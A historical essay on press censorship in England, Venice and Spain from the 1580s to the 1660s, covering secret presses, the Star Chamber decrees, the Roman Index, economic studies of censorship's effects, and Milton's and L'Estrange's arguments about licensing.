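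The Crown issued a warrant on 24 August to torture three of the people involved in the printing. Star Chamber later fined the owners of the houses, Knightley as much as £2,000. Penry escaped to Scotland but came back, and the government hanged him in 1593. Harvey gives the formal charge as an open letter to the queen. Waldegrave printed more than a hundred books in Scotland, some of them by King James VI, and returned to England when James inherited its throne in 1603. Most scholars now think the main author was Job Throckmorton, a Warwickshire landowner and member of Parliament, who died in 1601.

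Harvey seems too harsh in treating the affair as proof that the decree of 1586 did not work. The wardens knew the London shops but had no informants in country houses, and destroying Waldegrave's equipment only sent him to patrons who could supply more. But the printers had to keep moving, and they needed several wealthy households to risk ruin for them. In nearly a year they produced seven tracts, which a London shop working openly could have printed in a couple of months. The decree made secret printing slow and risky, though not enough to deter believers with rich friends.

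### Secret Catholic presses and books from abroad

Catholics had used similar methods a few years earlier. In 1581 Stephen Brinkley ran a hidden press at Stonor Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. He printed the Jesuit Edmund Campion's attack on the Protestant church, and sympathisers left copies on the benches of the university church in Oxford.

William Carter took the greater risk of printing in London. He had learned the trade from John Cawood, the queen's own printer. The High Commission questioned him in 1579 about Catholic books and eventually released him. In 1580 a new edition of *A Treatise of Schism* appeared, and officials read one of its allegories as an appeal to the women at court to kill Elizabeth. The Company helped trace the edition to Carter, and searchers found copies at his shop on Tower Hill. He refused to confess under torture. A court convicted him of treason on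 10 January 1584, and he was executed the next day.

Printing abroad was safer. Exiled English Catholics published their New Testament at Rheims in 1582, and under James I and Charles I, Protestant critics of royal policy increasingly used presses in the Netherlands. Clayton (2022), in *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England, 1588-1637*, traces a durable network of writers, printers and smugglers on both sides of the sea, with ties to political groups in England, and calls it the "North Sea underground". Printers in Amsterdam also sold weekly news-sheets, then a new product, to English readers. James banned these sheets in 1621, but by August a letter-writer reported that London printers were ignoring the ban and producing their own.

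Harvey estimates that about six hundred books were printed abroad for English readers between 1602 and 1640. The Company's records for those years contain nine mentions of action against imports. Customs officers, for example, certainly made other seizures, but far more books got in than officials stopped. When the Crown did catch an author, the punishment could be savage. In 1630 Star Chamber had Alexander Leighton whipped, mutilated, branded and imprisoned for life over an attack on bishops that he had published in the Netherlands.

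### The decree of 1637

By the 1630s both the Company and the bishops wanted new rules. The Stationers' Company had complained as early as 1604 that the decree of 1586 was ineffective, and had asked for a limit on the number of master printers, those who ran their own shops. Star Chamber set the limit at twenty in 1615, at the master printers' request. The limit worked quite well for a rule of this period, since there were 23 master printers by 1634 and 21 in 1636. Harvey considers it a failure because the number was over the limit in 1634.

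On 11 July 1637 the court issued a much longer decree, which kept the earlier orders in force and added to them. Rushworth prints all 33 clauses in *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*.

| Subject | 1586 | Added or changed in 1637 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | Owners report each one; none outside London except one at each university | Two per master printer, three for past heads of the Company | Artifact |
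| Printers | No newcomers until numbers fall | Twenty named masters, each with a £300 bond | Actor |
| Apprentices | One to three per member, by rank | The same limits for master printers; unemployed journeymen must be given work | Actor |
| Equipment makers | No rule | Four named type founders; carpenters, smiths and founders report their customers | Actor |
| Texts | Archbishop or bishop reads first; judges read law books | Licensers by subject; reprints need a new licence | Artifact |
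| Imprint | No rule | Names of printer, author and publisher on every item | Artifact, to identify the actor |
| Imports | No new rule | No English books from abroad; all others land at London for inspection | Artifact |
| Premises | Presses open to search | Landlords tell the Company before letting a room for printing | Actor |
| Heaviest penalties | Press destroyed; a year in prison; loss of the right to run a shop | Lifetime ban from printing; whipping and the pillory for unauthorised printers | Both |

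The drafters had clearly studied how people evaded the earlier rules. Publishers now had to give the licenser two copies of the manuscript, and he kept one so that nobody could change the text after he approved it. The drafters also blamed much secret printing on unemployment among journeymen, so they required each master to take on at least one if the Company sent one, even if he did not need the help. This was probably one of the more sensible clauses, since a secret press needed skilled men who were short of work.

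Harvey thinks the limits on presses and type were meant to hold output down to a level the licensers could manage, but the numbers don't support this very well. Twenty masters with two or three presses each would have had 40 to 60 presses, and London had 53 in 1583. Forty presses printing 1,000 sheets a day could produce 240,000 sheets in a six-day week, enough for 1,000 copies each of 120 sixteen-page pamphlets. No panel of chaplains could have read that much. The quotas were more useful for keeping the trade in few hands, because a printer who had signed a £300 bond and could lose his place among the twenty had a lot to lose by breaking the rules.

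The decree also benefited the Company. Primary Sources on Copyright quotes the literary historian Joseph Loewenstein's view that all but two of the new provisions served the London stationers' monopolies. One clause barred haberdashers and ironmongers from selling books, which probably did little to prevent sedition.

### Did the Company care more about piracy?

Several historians think the Company pursued piracy of its members' books harder than sedition. Clegg's *Press Censorship in Caroline England* describes protecting members' rights in their texts as the Company's main task apart from routine business. Its officers searched for presses that were copying a member's title or belonged to outsiders. Its lobbying also suggests this priority, since the cases behind the decree of 1586 concerned patents, including those for schoolbooks. Some stationers also sympathised with the religious reformers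 whose books they were supposed to seize, and in 1629 and 1630 members had to answer to the High Commission for publishing unlicensed pamphlets.

The Company did, however, help to catch Carter, and it destroyed Waldegrave's press. The Crown had granted its monopoly and could take it away, so the Company had to be seen to act. Officials had also tried offering rewards. An order of 1566, reprinted with *(A) Proclamation against Erroneous Books (1530)*, promised half of certain fines to whoever first seized or reported an illegal book. The reward was the same for heretical and pirated books, but when a book was pirated, the person who owned the rights was losing sales and would also press the wardens to act.

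The contrast was probably less sharp than the surviving records suggest. Disputes over copies went to the Company's own court, which kept its own minutes, while people caught with seditious books went before the High Commission. Even a guild that pursued piracy and sedition equally would therefore have left more evidence of piracy. The Company probably did pursue piracy harder in ordinary years, given its incentives, but nobody can prove this by counting cases in its books. In an emergency, the Crown did not depend on the wardens. A nobleman's agents, for example, caught the Marprelate printers.

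### How strict was the control?

For much of the twentieth century, historians described press control in this period as tight. McElligott (2023), in *The Theory and Practice of Censorship*, traces this view to Frederick Siebert, whose 1952 history of press freedom compared Tudor and Stuart control with that of Communist Russia. The Marxist historian Christopher Hill thought the government was attempting something like thought control and that control was strictest after 1637. Both men saw the Stationers' Company as a diligent enforcer.

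The register does not show such a system. The table combines figures that Deazley and Harvey take largely from Greg and from Clegg's earlier books. The last column is the product of the other two and is only a rough guide.

| Date | Entries that record official approval | Printed titles entered in the register | Implied share of titles with recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 3% | Nearly all | About 3% |
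| 1584 | 24% | Under 25% | Under 6% |
| 1585 | 13–16% | Under 20% | About 3% or less |
| 1592 | About 67% | About 50% | About a third |
| 1596 | 40% | Under 40% | About 15% |
| 1620s | 84% | 49% | About 41% |

Harvey gives the 84 per cent for the 1620s as a share of all books printed, but it makes sense only as a share of entries. Greg estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of London books were entered over the whole period from 1576 to 1640, which is higher than most of the other figures for entry. Whitgift's panel raised recorded approvals from 47 per cent of entries in 1587 to 86 per cent in 1590, but the share fell back within a few years. In the 1630s, when the Company ordered printers to include the licence in the book, only about a third of books carried one.

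Clegg concludes that Elizabethan censorship was occasional and aimed at particular books. Elizabeth issued eleven proclamations against printed works in 44 years, which covered most of the texts her government suppressed. Clegg estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of the books printed in England from 1603 to 1625 led to any attempt to suppress them or punish the people responsible.

That last figure counts only books that reached print in England. It leaves out manuscripts that a chaplain refused, books that authors never wrote and everything printed in Amsterdam. It also doesn't measure how far one punishment could frighten other people. John Stubbes's 1579 pamphlet against Elizabeth's proposed marriage to a French duke would count as one suppressed title, but an executioner cut off the right hands of Stubbes and his publisher for it in the marketplace at Westminster. Clayton quotes the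 historian William Camden, who was there and remembered the crowd standing silent.

An author could be punished for a book that had been officially licensed, as the case of William Prynne, a puritan lawyer, shows. A chaplain had approved his *Histrio-mastix*, a huge attack on the theatre, after reading only sixty pages. In 1634 Star Chamber had Prynne's ears cut off for passages that seemed to insult the queen, and it fined the chaplain £50. Clegg describes how historians have disagreed about the trial. Siebert took it as a sign of growing repression, while Kevin Sharpe thought that Prynne got what he deserved and aroused little sympathy. David Cressy replied that the punishment went beyond anything before it and divided opinion. A single trial cannot settle how the system usually worked.

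Anthony Milton objected in 1998 that counting bans misses much of what licensers did. They often altered a manuscript instead of rejecting it, and sometimes softened a puritan's language to help him get published. Rival groups in the Church competed to appoint the licensers, because an approved book could pass for orthodox doctrine. On this view, a book could go through the whole procedure and have an ordinary entry in the register even though a licenser had censored it.

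McElligott replies that Clegg and others measure the government against an aim it never had. In his account, officials wanted to stop the few works they thought most dangerous, not to read every almanac, and they could be effective when they gave those works their full attention. This fits the pursuit of Carter and Marprelate fairly well, but the six hundred books from abroad are harder to reconcile with it. Much of McElligott's evidence also comes from the campaign against royalist newsbooks in the late 1640s, when a different government was in charge.

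## The Catholic Index and the Inquisitions, 1559 to 1700

In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of forbidden books, which condemned about a thousand writings at once, whereas Elizabeth I banned books a few at a time. The Lateran rule of 1515 had required approval before printing, but it had no effect on books that Protestants had already printed in Wittenberg or Geneva. A list of banned titles covered those too, and anyone checking a shop or a crate could use it without reading the books.

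Earlier lists of banned books each applied to one country or city, whereas Paul meant his for the whole Church. The University of Paris published what the University of Notre Dame calls the first formal Index in 1544, and the University of Louvain, in the Low Countries, followed in 1546. By 1559 authorities in Portugal, Spain, Venice and Milan had drawn up lists as well.

### What the lists banned

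According to *Freedom of the Press?* by Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023), more than half of the writings condemned in Paul's Index contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. The Index also included Italian classics by Boccaccio and Machiavelli. Printers and booksellers protested. The Council of Trent, an assembly of bishops then reforming the Church, revised the list but could not agree on a final version, so a papal commission completed it in 1564.

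Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) explain in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* that this second list, the Tridentine Index, had three parts. One named heretics and banned all their works, past and future, as Leo X had done with Luther. Another banned particular books by authors still in the Church, and the last covered anonymous works. Becker and colleagues count about 2,100 authors on the sixteenth-century lists, roughly 65 per cent of whom had all their works banned. Even Aristotle and Cicero appear on the lists, typically because a Protestant had written the preface to an edition.

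The Tridentine Index also contained ten rules covering whole classes of books, including books it didn't list. The seventh banned immoral and obscene books without defining either word. A publisher could look up a title in the list, but could only guess whether a new comedy broke the seventh rule. Comino, Galasso and Graziano think this uncertainty helped turn publishers away from literature (*Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, 2024).

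The rules allowed expurgation of books with only a few objectionable passages. A censor marked the passages, and a printer could sell the book once they were removed. The process was slow and unpredictable, which made it unattractive to publishers with money tied up in stock. A few listed books did reappear in Venice with a note that they were *ricorrette con grandissima diligenza*, "revised with great diligence".

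Theologians, lawyers and scholars could also get licences from the Church to read forbidden books for their work. These licences added a control on people to the ban on books, so one man could lawfully keep a book that his neighbour would be tried for owning.

In 1571 the papacy set up a department, the Congregation of the Index, to manage the list. Drafts of 1590 and 1593 never came into force, and Clement VIII issued the third main Index in 1596. Outside Catholic territory, librarians at Oxford consulted the Index to find the best Protestant scholarship to buy, according to The New York Review of Books.

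In practice, each ruler decided whether the Roman lists applied. Bavaria, Portugal and the Low Countries adopted the rules of 1564, while France and most of Germany did not. Spain kept its own lists. Even in Italy, the pope directly ruled only the central part, and Venice, the most important printing city, lay outside it.

### Why Venice gave way

Grendler's *The Roman Inquisition and the Venetian Press, 1540-1605* (1977) estimates that Venice printed at least half of the books produced in sixteenth-century Italy. Comino and colleagues put the share at about three quarters. Nuovo's 2010 lecture *The Book Trade in the Italian Renaissance* puts the city's output for the century at more than 27,000 editions, or about 270 a year. A papal ban that Venice ignored would therefore have had little effect on the Italian trade.

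Until the 1540s Venice did ignore them. The republic was on good terms with Henry VIII and with the Schmalkaldic League, an alliance of German Protestant princes, and did not want to offend either by hunting heretics. In 1547 Henry died and the emperor, Charles V, defeated the league. Venice had lost its friends just as the Ottoman Empire was threatening its trade, and it needed the support of the pope and the emperor. That spring it created a magistracy for heresy, which became the Venetian Inquisition. Three churchmen and three noblemen sat on it. The churchmen passed sentence, but the republic kept a veto because the noblemen had to authorise any arrest.

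For a decade the new court caused most publishers little trouble. In 1548 officials burned 1,400 books in Piazza San Marco and at the Rialto, fewer copies than two ordinary editions. The government had a list of banned books drafted in 1549 but dropped it after publishers objected, and did the same with another list in 1554. Publishers of Hebrew books fared worse. When the Roman Inquisition ordered the burning of the Talmud throughout Italy in 1553, Venice obeyed, and Hebrew printing stopped in the city for at least ten years. The son of one printer, Giustiniani, put his father's loss at around 24,000 ducats.

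Paul IV pressed Venice hard to enforce the Index of 1559, and this time the republic complied.

### Searches, customs and trials

The Church enforced the Index largely by making people inform on one another. It required Catholics to denounce anyone who owned or sold forbidden books, and priests could refuse absolution to penitents who kept silent. Anyone caught with a banned book had to say who had sold it, which led investigators back to the shop. Owning a heretical book could itself lead to a trial for heresy.

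Inspectors examined imported books at the customs house. From 1569 a new law also let them search the shops and warehouses of printers and publishers. Over the next two years they searched systematically and took away thousands of books. One publisher, Bindoni, had kept banned books in his warehouse, and the court sentenced him to penances that included fasting on bread and water every Friday for a year. Other booksellers spent a few days in prison or a year under house arrest.

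The historian Horatio Brown counted 101 press cases before the Venetian Inquisition between 1547 and 1585, fewer than three a year in a city that published more than 250 editions annually. The law set fines of 50 to 100 ducats, but judges usually imposed less and considered what the offender could pay. Confiscation often cost far more than the fine, as it had for Giustiniani. In the test for when breaking the rule pays, the seized stock was usually the larger part of the penalty, and its value grew with the size of the shop.

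Smugglers still got some banned books past the customs house, and licensed readers owned others legally. Braida notes in *Literature in the Hands of Censors* that publishers also put false dates on editions of Latin poets such as Ovid and Catullus, whom the censors considered obscene. Some Venetian authors published abroad. Paolo Sarpi's hostile history of the Council of Trent, for example, came out in London in 1619 under a false name.

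It is uncertain how many banned books got through. Grendler, who worked from the court's own records, concluded that the Inquisition and the state "quarantined all but a few Italians against Protestant literature". Those records survive almost complete, so his judgement is better founded than most, but they leave out smugglers who were never caught. Comino and colleagues also read the evidence as showing a small black market, mainly in religious books.

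The strict period did not last. The rules issued with the Index of 1596 let local churchmen ban unlisted books they thought immoral. Venetian printers objected, the republic supported them, and Rome gave way on most points in a formal agreement. During the seventeenth century banned books circulated in Venice again, and eventually printers there produced them.

### What happened to Venetian publishers

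To measure the damage, Comino and colleagues studied 27 family firms that were publishing in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. Between 1520 and 1547, before the Inquisition arrived, 18 "exposed" firms had published at least one book that later appeared on an Index, and the other nine had not. The researchers compared how the two groups' yearly output changed between 1537 and 1587. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the firms equally, such as a bad year for trade.

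Until 1559 the two groups' output moved together, as one would expect if nobody enforced the earlier lists. After that, the average exposed firm published 6.6 fewer new editions a year than if it had kept pace with the others, a shortfall of about 49 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about one edition to twelve. The banned titles explain very little of the shortfall. They had made up only 3.5 per cent of the exposed firms' earlier output, and excluding them reduces the shortfall only to 6.3 editions.

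The 49 per cent figure overstates what the exposed firms lost, because their rivals took some of their customers. Measured against 20 German and Swiss firms, the exposed Venetian firms published about three fewer editions a year and the unexposed ones about three and a half more. Multiplying these changes by the number of firms in each group gives a net loss of about 24 editions a year, or about an eighth of the sample's average output. By this rough estimate, more business moved between Venetian firms than disappeared.

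The largest publishers also changed. In 1537–46 they were Bindoni, Scoto and Nicolini, all of them exposed. By 1578–87 they were Giunta, Gardane and Rampazetto, none of them exposed. Literature in Italian suffered most. New editions in a typical literary genre fell from about ten a year to five, and exposed firms became less likely to publish writers of their own century, even those no Index named. After 1559, about seven new firms entered the trade each year, up from about five and a half, but the increase came from firms that lasted less than three years.

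The study's division of firms into two groups is open to question because a single listed book was enough to count a firm as exposed. Busy firms were more likely to have printed one by chance, so the results may partly reflect large firms losing their lead for ordinary reasons. Firms with many listed books also did no worse than firms with few. The study's suggested explanation, that a single ban could taint a publisher's name, is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if exposed firms had specialised in a kind of book that was going out of fashion. The timing favours the study's explanation, since the gap between the groups opened only after 1559 and had reached nearly ten editions a year by 1585.

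### Spain

The Spanish crown relied much less on negotiation with the trade. Ferdinand and Isabella had required licences for printing and importing books since 1502. In September 1558, after officials discovered Protestant groups in Valladolid and Seville, a royal law for Castile made the rules far harsher. Every new book needed a licence from the royal council. A secretary signed each page of the approved manuscript, and the printer had to submit the finished book for comparison with it. Anyone who printed without a licence, or imported unlicensed books in Spanish, faced death and the loss of all their property.

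The law worked alongside the Spanish Inquisition, which dated from 1478 and answered to the crown. The Inquisition published its own Indexes, including those of 1551, 1559 and 1583. It adopted the ten Tridentine rules but never treated a Roman list as binding. A Spanish printer therefore needed the council's approval before printing a book, and the Inquisition could still ban it afterwards.

Reading Religion's review of *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* describes two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but could not get around the stricter censorship of the late 1550s. The University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* uses a popular Spanish prayer book of 1560, which the authorities banned, to show how forbidden works still circulated underground or were printed abroad.

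The effect of the death penalty in Spain's law of 1558 is hard to judge because there was little forbidden printing left to stop. Becker and colleagues estimate that even before the Spanish Index of 1551, printers in a given city in the region had a less than 1 per cent chance of publishing a given listed author in a given decade. Around Paris before its first Index, the chance was more than 6 per cent. Spanish inquisitors had been pursuing such authors and their printers for decades, and Spain's printing trade was small and paid a lot for paper.

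### Listed authors across Europe

The Spanish figures come from a much larger comparison by Becker and colleagues, who tested whether printers dropped authors listed on an Index faster than unlisted ones. They matched the names on nine sets of Indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 European editions printed up to 1650. For each Index, they compared listed with unlisted authors in cities within 500 kilometres, over the three decades on either side of its publication.

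In most cases, authors became less likely to be published after they were listed. For an author on the Paris list of 1544, the chance of publication fell by 1.5 percentage points from 6.6 per cent, a drop of 23 per cent. The falls after the Indexes of Louvain, Venice and Parma were similar in size. After the Roman Index of 1559 the chance dropped by a third, but from only 1.5 per cent, and the statistical evidence is weaker. The Portuguese list made no clear difference.

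Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. The Paris list had no legal force outside France, yet printers there also cut back on the listed authors, by 1.3 points compared with 2.1 inside France. Either readers were losing interest or other rulers were banning the same people, as the emperor's theologians at Louvain certainly were. The extra 0.8-point fall inside France is a more cautious estimate of the list's effect. Falls were usually larger in cities near the place of issue than in distant ones, which also suggests enforcement, but most of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable.

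The result for Venice is odd because the study finds an effect from the list of 1549, which Comino and colleagues say the republic never enforced. The fall appears even when the comparison stops after ten years, rather than running for thirty and picking up the Index of 1559 and the searches of 1569. Charles V's victory may well account for some of the fall, since the 500-kilometre circle includes Augsburg, a Protestant city that had just surrendered to him.

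Becker and colleagues also studied where famous people moved, using places of birth and death between 1450 and 1650. A city that printed 10 per cent more forbidden books attracted about 0.4 per cent more famous migrants in the next decade, and the link was strongest for academics. This correlation is small and may not be causal, since a tolerant or prosperous city might attract both scholars and publishers willing to take risks.

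### Italian scholars

Blasutto and de la Croix attribute the largest effect to the Index. They collected nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues and checked who appeared on an Index. The median fell from 93 publications for members active in 1470–1539 to 27 for those active in 1680–1749. Censors had mostly banned work by the most published scholars. The median censored author had about 1,200 publications in the earlier period but only about 170 in the later one. They take this drop as a sign that gifted people had moved to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, for instance, gave up mathematics in Rome and became an authority on church law.

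To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model in which each generation of authors learns from the books of the one before. Books are either conformist or "revolutionary", and the Church removes a fraction β of the revolutionary ones. If the odds are the ratio of revolutionary to conformist authors, the model reduces to

*next generation's odds = (1 − β) × (present odds)².*

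The odds are squared because the more common type leaves more and better books to learn from. Without censorship, revolutionary authors gain ground if they start with more than half the total. They made up an estimated 52 per cent in 1470–1539, which is odds of about 1.08, and β is estimated at 18 per cent. Squaring 1.08 gives about 1.17, but removing 18 per cent lowers it to 0.96, and the odds keep falling from there. In the model, the revolutionary share is 29 per cent by 1680–1749, compared with 62 per cent without censorship.

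The main result is that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749 without censorship. This is a rise from 4.2 to 6.0 on a logarithmic scale, or about six times as many publications for a typical scholar. British scholars of the period had about five times as many publications as Italian scholars, so censorship accounts for the entire gap in the model.

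That probably attributes too much to censorship. The paper tests several rival explanations. Holding Italian incomes at their fifteenth-century level raises the result by only 12 per cent, and plague and shorter lives have even smaller effects. Alternative versions of the model put the effect of censorship at between 27 and 59 per cent. But the starting share of 52 per cent was inferred by fitting the model to the data, not observed. It is very close to the tipping point, and if the true figure was 48 per cent, the same equation would predict that Italy moved towards conformity even without the Index. Library catalogues also count reprints made long after an author's death, so they partly measure later fame.

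The raw figures are less ambitious and perhaps more persuasive. They show median publications per published scholar, by region and period.

| Region | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

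France was also Catholic and censored books, but its median fell by only a quarter, while Italy's fell by 71 per cent and that of Spain and Portugal by 87 per cent. The steepest declines came where inquisitors searched and prosecuted for generations, even though forbidden books kept getting in. But Italy was also losing trade to the Atlantic ports in these years, and there are too few regions to separate the two causes. The Venetian evidence is stronger because the exposed and unexposed firms worked in the same city, and the gap between them opened only when the republic began to enforce a list.

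## The collapse and return of licensing in England, 1641 to 1694

The Italian and Spanish inquisitions outlasted the seventeenth century, but the English system of press control broke down within months. Charles I summoned Parliament in November 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. In July 1641 it abolished Star Chamber and the High Commission, the two courts that had punished illegal printing, and Star Chamber's decree of 1637 lost its force. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 2009) describes the collapse of a century-long partnership between the Crown and the London Stationers' Company. The Company's rights in its members' titles were now as vulnerable as the government's control over what they printed.

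### The boom of 1641

Just over 600 titles a year survive from the 1630s, according to a history excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2023). The figure rises to 848 for 1640, 2,042 for 1641 and about 4,000 for 1642. *The end of censorship* (Clegg, 2009) cites the historian David Cressy, who counts this "explosion of print" among the most revolutionary features of the English Revolution. Richard Atkyns, a royalist who had lost much of his estate in the civil war, blamed the abolition of Star Chamber. He wrote in *The Original and Growth of Printing* (1664) that once it had gone, "every Malcontent vented his Passion in Print".

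The timing partly supports him. In 1640 the licensers were still at work, and the number of titles rose by only about two fifths, even though the Scottish war and two new parliaments gave people plenty to write about. In 1641 it rose by 140 per cent. Control had effectively ended some months before July. Parliament freed William Prynne and other imprisoned authors in November 1640, and in December arrested Archbishop Laud, whose chaplains did much of the licensing.

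Figures for later years suggest that politics mattered at least as much. George Thomason, a London bookseller, tried to collect every pamphlet as it came out. The British Museum's 1908 catalogue of his collection lists about 700 items for 1641, nearly 2,000 for 1642 and 1,100 for 1643, the year licensing returned. The number fell to about 700 in 1644 but was back up to 1,400 in 1648, when civil war broke out again, even though licensing was still in force.

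The jump in titles in 1641 is also smaller than it looks. A book of forty sheets takes as much presswork as twenty pamphlets of two sheets, so printers who gave up large books could produce many more titles without using more paper. Thomason saved items that would probably have disappeared if they had come out ten years earlier. The loss of control probably explains the boom's timing and why London printers could work openly, but the boom's size owed more to the quarrel between king and Parliament.

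### The ordinance of 1643

Parliament had not meant to free the press, and the stationers worked hard to persuade its members that the old arrangement could be useful. On 14 June 1643 the two houses ordered that nobody print a book or pamphlet until a licenser had approved it and the Company had entered it in the register. British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers* lists twelve clergymen for divinity and other licensers for law. Parliament also authorised the Company's officers to seize books that infringed another stationer's registered title, so a measure against sedition again covered piracy too. Unlike the decree of 1637, the ordinance did not limit the number of printers. It relied mainly on artifact-level control, through the approval of texts.

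The poet John Milton had already ignored these rules to publish a pamphlet in favour of divorce, and in August 1644 the Company complained about him to Parliament. His reply, *Areopagitica*, came out that November. It was also unlicensed, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and it carried Milton's name but not the printer's. About a quarter of known books and pamphlets from the 1400s to the 1700s lack a printer's name, according to *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (2023), a paper on identifying printers by their damaged type. In 2020 Christopher Warren and colleagues used damaged type to attribute *Areopagitica* to two London printers, Matthew Simmons and Thomas Paine.

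### Milton's case that licensing could not work

*Areopagitica* is best known as a defence of liberty. Milton held that people cannot really choose truth or virtue unless they have met the alternatives, and that whoever destroys a good book "kills reason itself". He also argued at length that licensing would fail to achieve its own aims, which even a reader who did not value liberty could have accepted.

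Milton first argued that if Parliament wanted to protect morals by controlling books, it would also have to control things that licensers never saw. It would have to license songs, dances and conversation, and send inspectors to examine the lutes and guitars in every house. Books already in print were a more practical problem, because licensers read only new manuscripts. Officials would also have to catalogue existing books, ban the bad ones and inspect every import, which would take as many officials as the Inquisition employed. Milton also pointed to a royalist newsbook attacking Parliament, which reached London readers every week, on sheets still wet from the press, despite the ordinance. He probably meant *Mercurius Aulicus*, which royalists printed at Oxford and sympathisers reprinted in London.

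He next argued that a good licenser would have to be more learned and judicious than most authors, but nobody with those gifts would want to spend his days reading bad manuscripts, so the job would go to men who were ignorant, careless or greedy. Even an honest licenser would favour accepted opinions, because a new truth looks like an error at first and he could get into trouble for passing it. Licensing would thus protect old mistakes from correction. It would also spoil good books, since an author who thought of an improvement during printing would have to take it back to the licenser or leave it out.

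The argument about staffing is weaker than it sounds. If the twelve divinity licensers had shared all 2,042 titles of 1641, each would have read about 170 a year, or three or four a week, many of them only a few sheets long. That workload was possible. The wet sheets are better evidence, because hiring more licensers would not have helped if printers never submitted their manuscripts.

Milton accepted some regulation of printing. He approved of an earlier order that at least the printer's name be recorded, and he accepted that officials could burn a harmful book and punish those responsible after publication. In effect, he asked Parliament to replace a rule on texts with a rule that identified people, although his own pamphlet did not name its printer. He also refused to extend toleration to Catholicism. *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica* (Dobranski, 2012) examines the tensions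 in Milton's broad appeals for liberty, and these exceptions are an obvious source of them. Parliament kept the ordinance, and in 1651 Milton himself licensed a government newsbook for the new republic.

### Printers' bonds and the republic's newsbooks

Parliament executed Charles I in January 1649 and faced a stream of hostile royalist newsbooks. In September it passed an act that brought back the £300 bond of 1637. Each printer promised not to print unlicensed or seditious work and found others to guarantee the money, which gave them a reason to watch him too. An act of 1653, which British History Online reproduces, let the Council of State, the republic's executive, decide which printing houses could stay open and how many presses and apprentices each could have.

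These measures were part of a campaign that succeeded in suppressing the royalist press. McElligott calls this a "remarkable feat" and attributes it to a variety of bodies and mechanisms. It counts against Milton's prediction, though the authorities succeeded by hunting for particular printers rather than reading manuscripts. In 1655 Oliver Cromwell, by then head of state, suppressed every newsbook except those he or his council licensed. Only two titles continued, according to Gale, a publisher of historical archives. Cromwell's officials lacked the resources to stop every hostile pamphlet too. A newsbook is much easier to trace than a pamphlet sold once, because it has to appear every week and reach regular buyers.

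### The act of 1662, clause by clause

After Charles II took the throne in 1660, Parliament treated the laws of the previous eighteen years as void because no king had signed them. Star Chamber had also been abolished, so licensing needed a new statute. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) explains that a first bill failed in 1661 because the House of Commons would not exempt the houses of peers (nobles) from search. In May 1662, a royal minister told the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped to cause the civil war. A second bill, which included an exemption for peers, became law nine days later.

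The opening clauses of the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* deal with texts. Before printing a book, the publisher had to enter it in the Company's register and get the right official to approve all of it, including the preface and dedication. The Lord Chancellor or the chief judges approved law books, the secretaries of state books on history and politics, and the Earl Marshal books on heraldry. Nearly everything else went to the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London, though the universities could approve most books printed on their own presses. As in 1637, the licenser could keep a copy of an English manuscript. Printers had to put their names on everything they printed, including ballads, but had to name the author only if the licenser asked.

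The act kept the 1637 rules that banned English books from abroad and required all other imported books to be inspected in London. Customs officers could lose their jobs for releasing a bale before a scholar and a member of the Company had inspected it. But a qualified London bookseller could import bound books at least ten years old, unless they had already been prohibited.

Parliament also revived the 1637 limits of twenty master printers and two presses each, or three for past heads of the Company, along with the £300 bond. It barred new masters until the number of existing ones had fallen to twenty, not counting the king's and the universities' printers, and it let the bishops allow extra presses for a special public need. The act also limited master type founders to four and made them report their customers, although Deazley lists the rules on founders among the parts of the 1637 decree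 that Parliament dropped.

The penalty for setting up a press without telling the Company was only £5, a sixtieth of the bond. The heavier penalty was exclusion from the trade, for three years after a first offence and for life after a second. Judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment short of death or mutilation.

The towns where printing was legal have to be worked out from several clauses. The bishops chose the twenty masters, the universities had their own presses, and a late addition allowed one press at York under the archbishop's supervision. Personal exceptions let the booksellers of Westminster Hall keep their stalls and the printer John Streater continue "as if this Act had never beene made". Two years later, Streater printed Atkyns's book.

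The Company no longer had sole charge of searches. Its officers, or royal messengers with a warrant from the king or a secretary of state, could take a constable into any shop or house where they suspected illegal printing. They could demand to see the licence and seize the sheets and the workers. They needed a special warrant from the king or a secretary to search the house of a peer or of anyone outside the book trade. Sir Richard Knightley, who had hidden the Marprelate press, was not a peer, but he was outside the book trade, so this rule would have kept the Company's wardens out of his house without a special warrant.

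### Why Roger L'Estrange distrusted the guild

Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, thought Parliament was wrong to rely on the stationers to find illegal books. In *Considerations and Proposals in Order to the Regulation of the Press* (1663) he put the number of master printers in London at about sixty, three times the legal limit. Many stationers had made their living from anti-royalist books before 1660, and he did not expect them to hunt for such books now at their own expense. He wanted someone from outside the trade to supervise it, and the tract effectively won him the job. In August 1663 he became Surveyor of the Press, with power to license books that the act had not clearly assigned to anyone else.

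L'Estrange also wanted to make many more people answerable for illegal printing. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Press as a Hostile Power*, an old newspaper item, reproduces his list of the people involved, which runs from type founders, smiths and joiners to ballad singers, coachmen and sailors. He suggested punishments ranging from death to humiliations such as wearing a noose instead of a hatband, or one red stocking and one blue.

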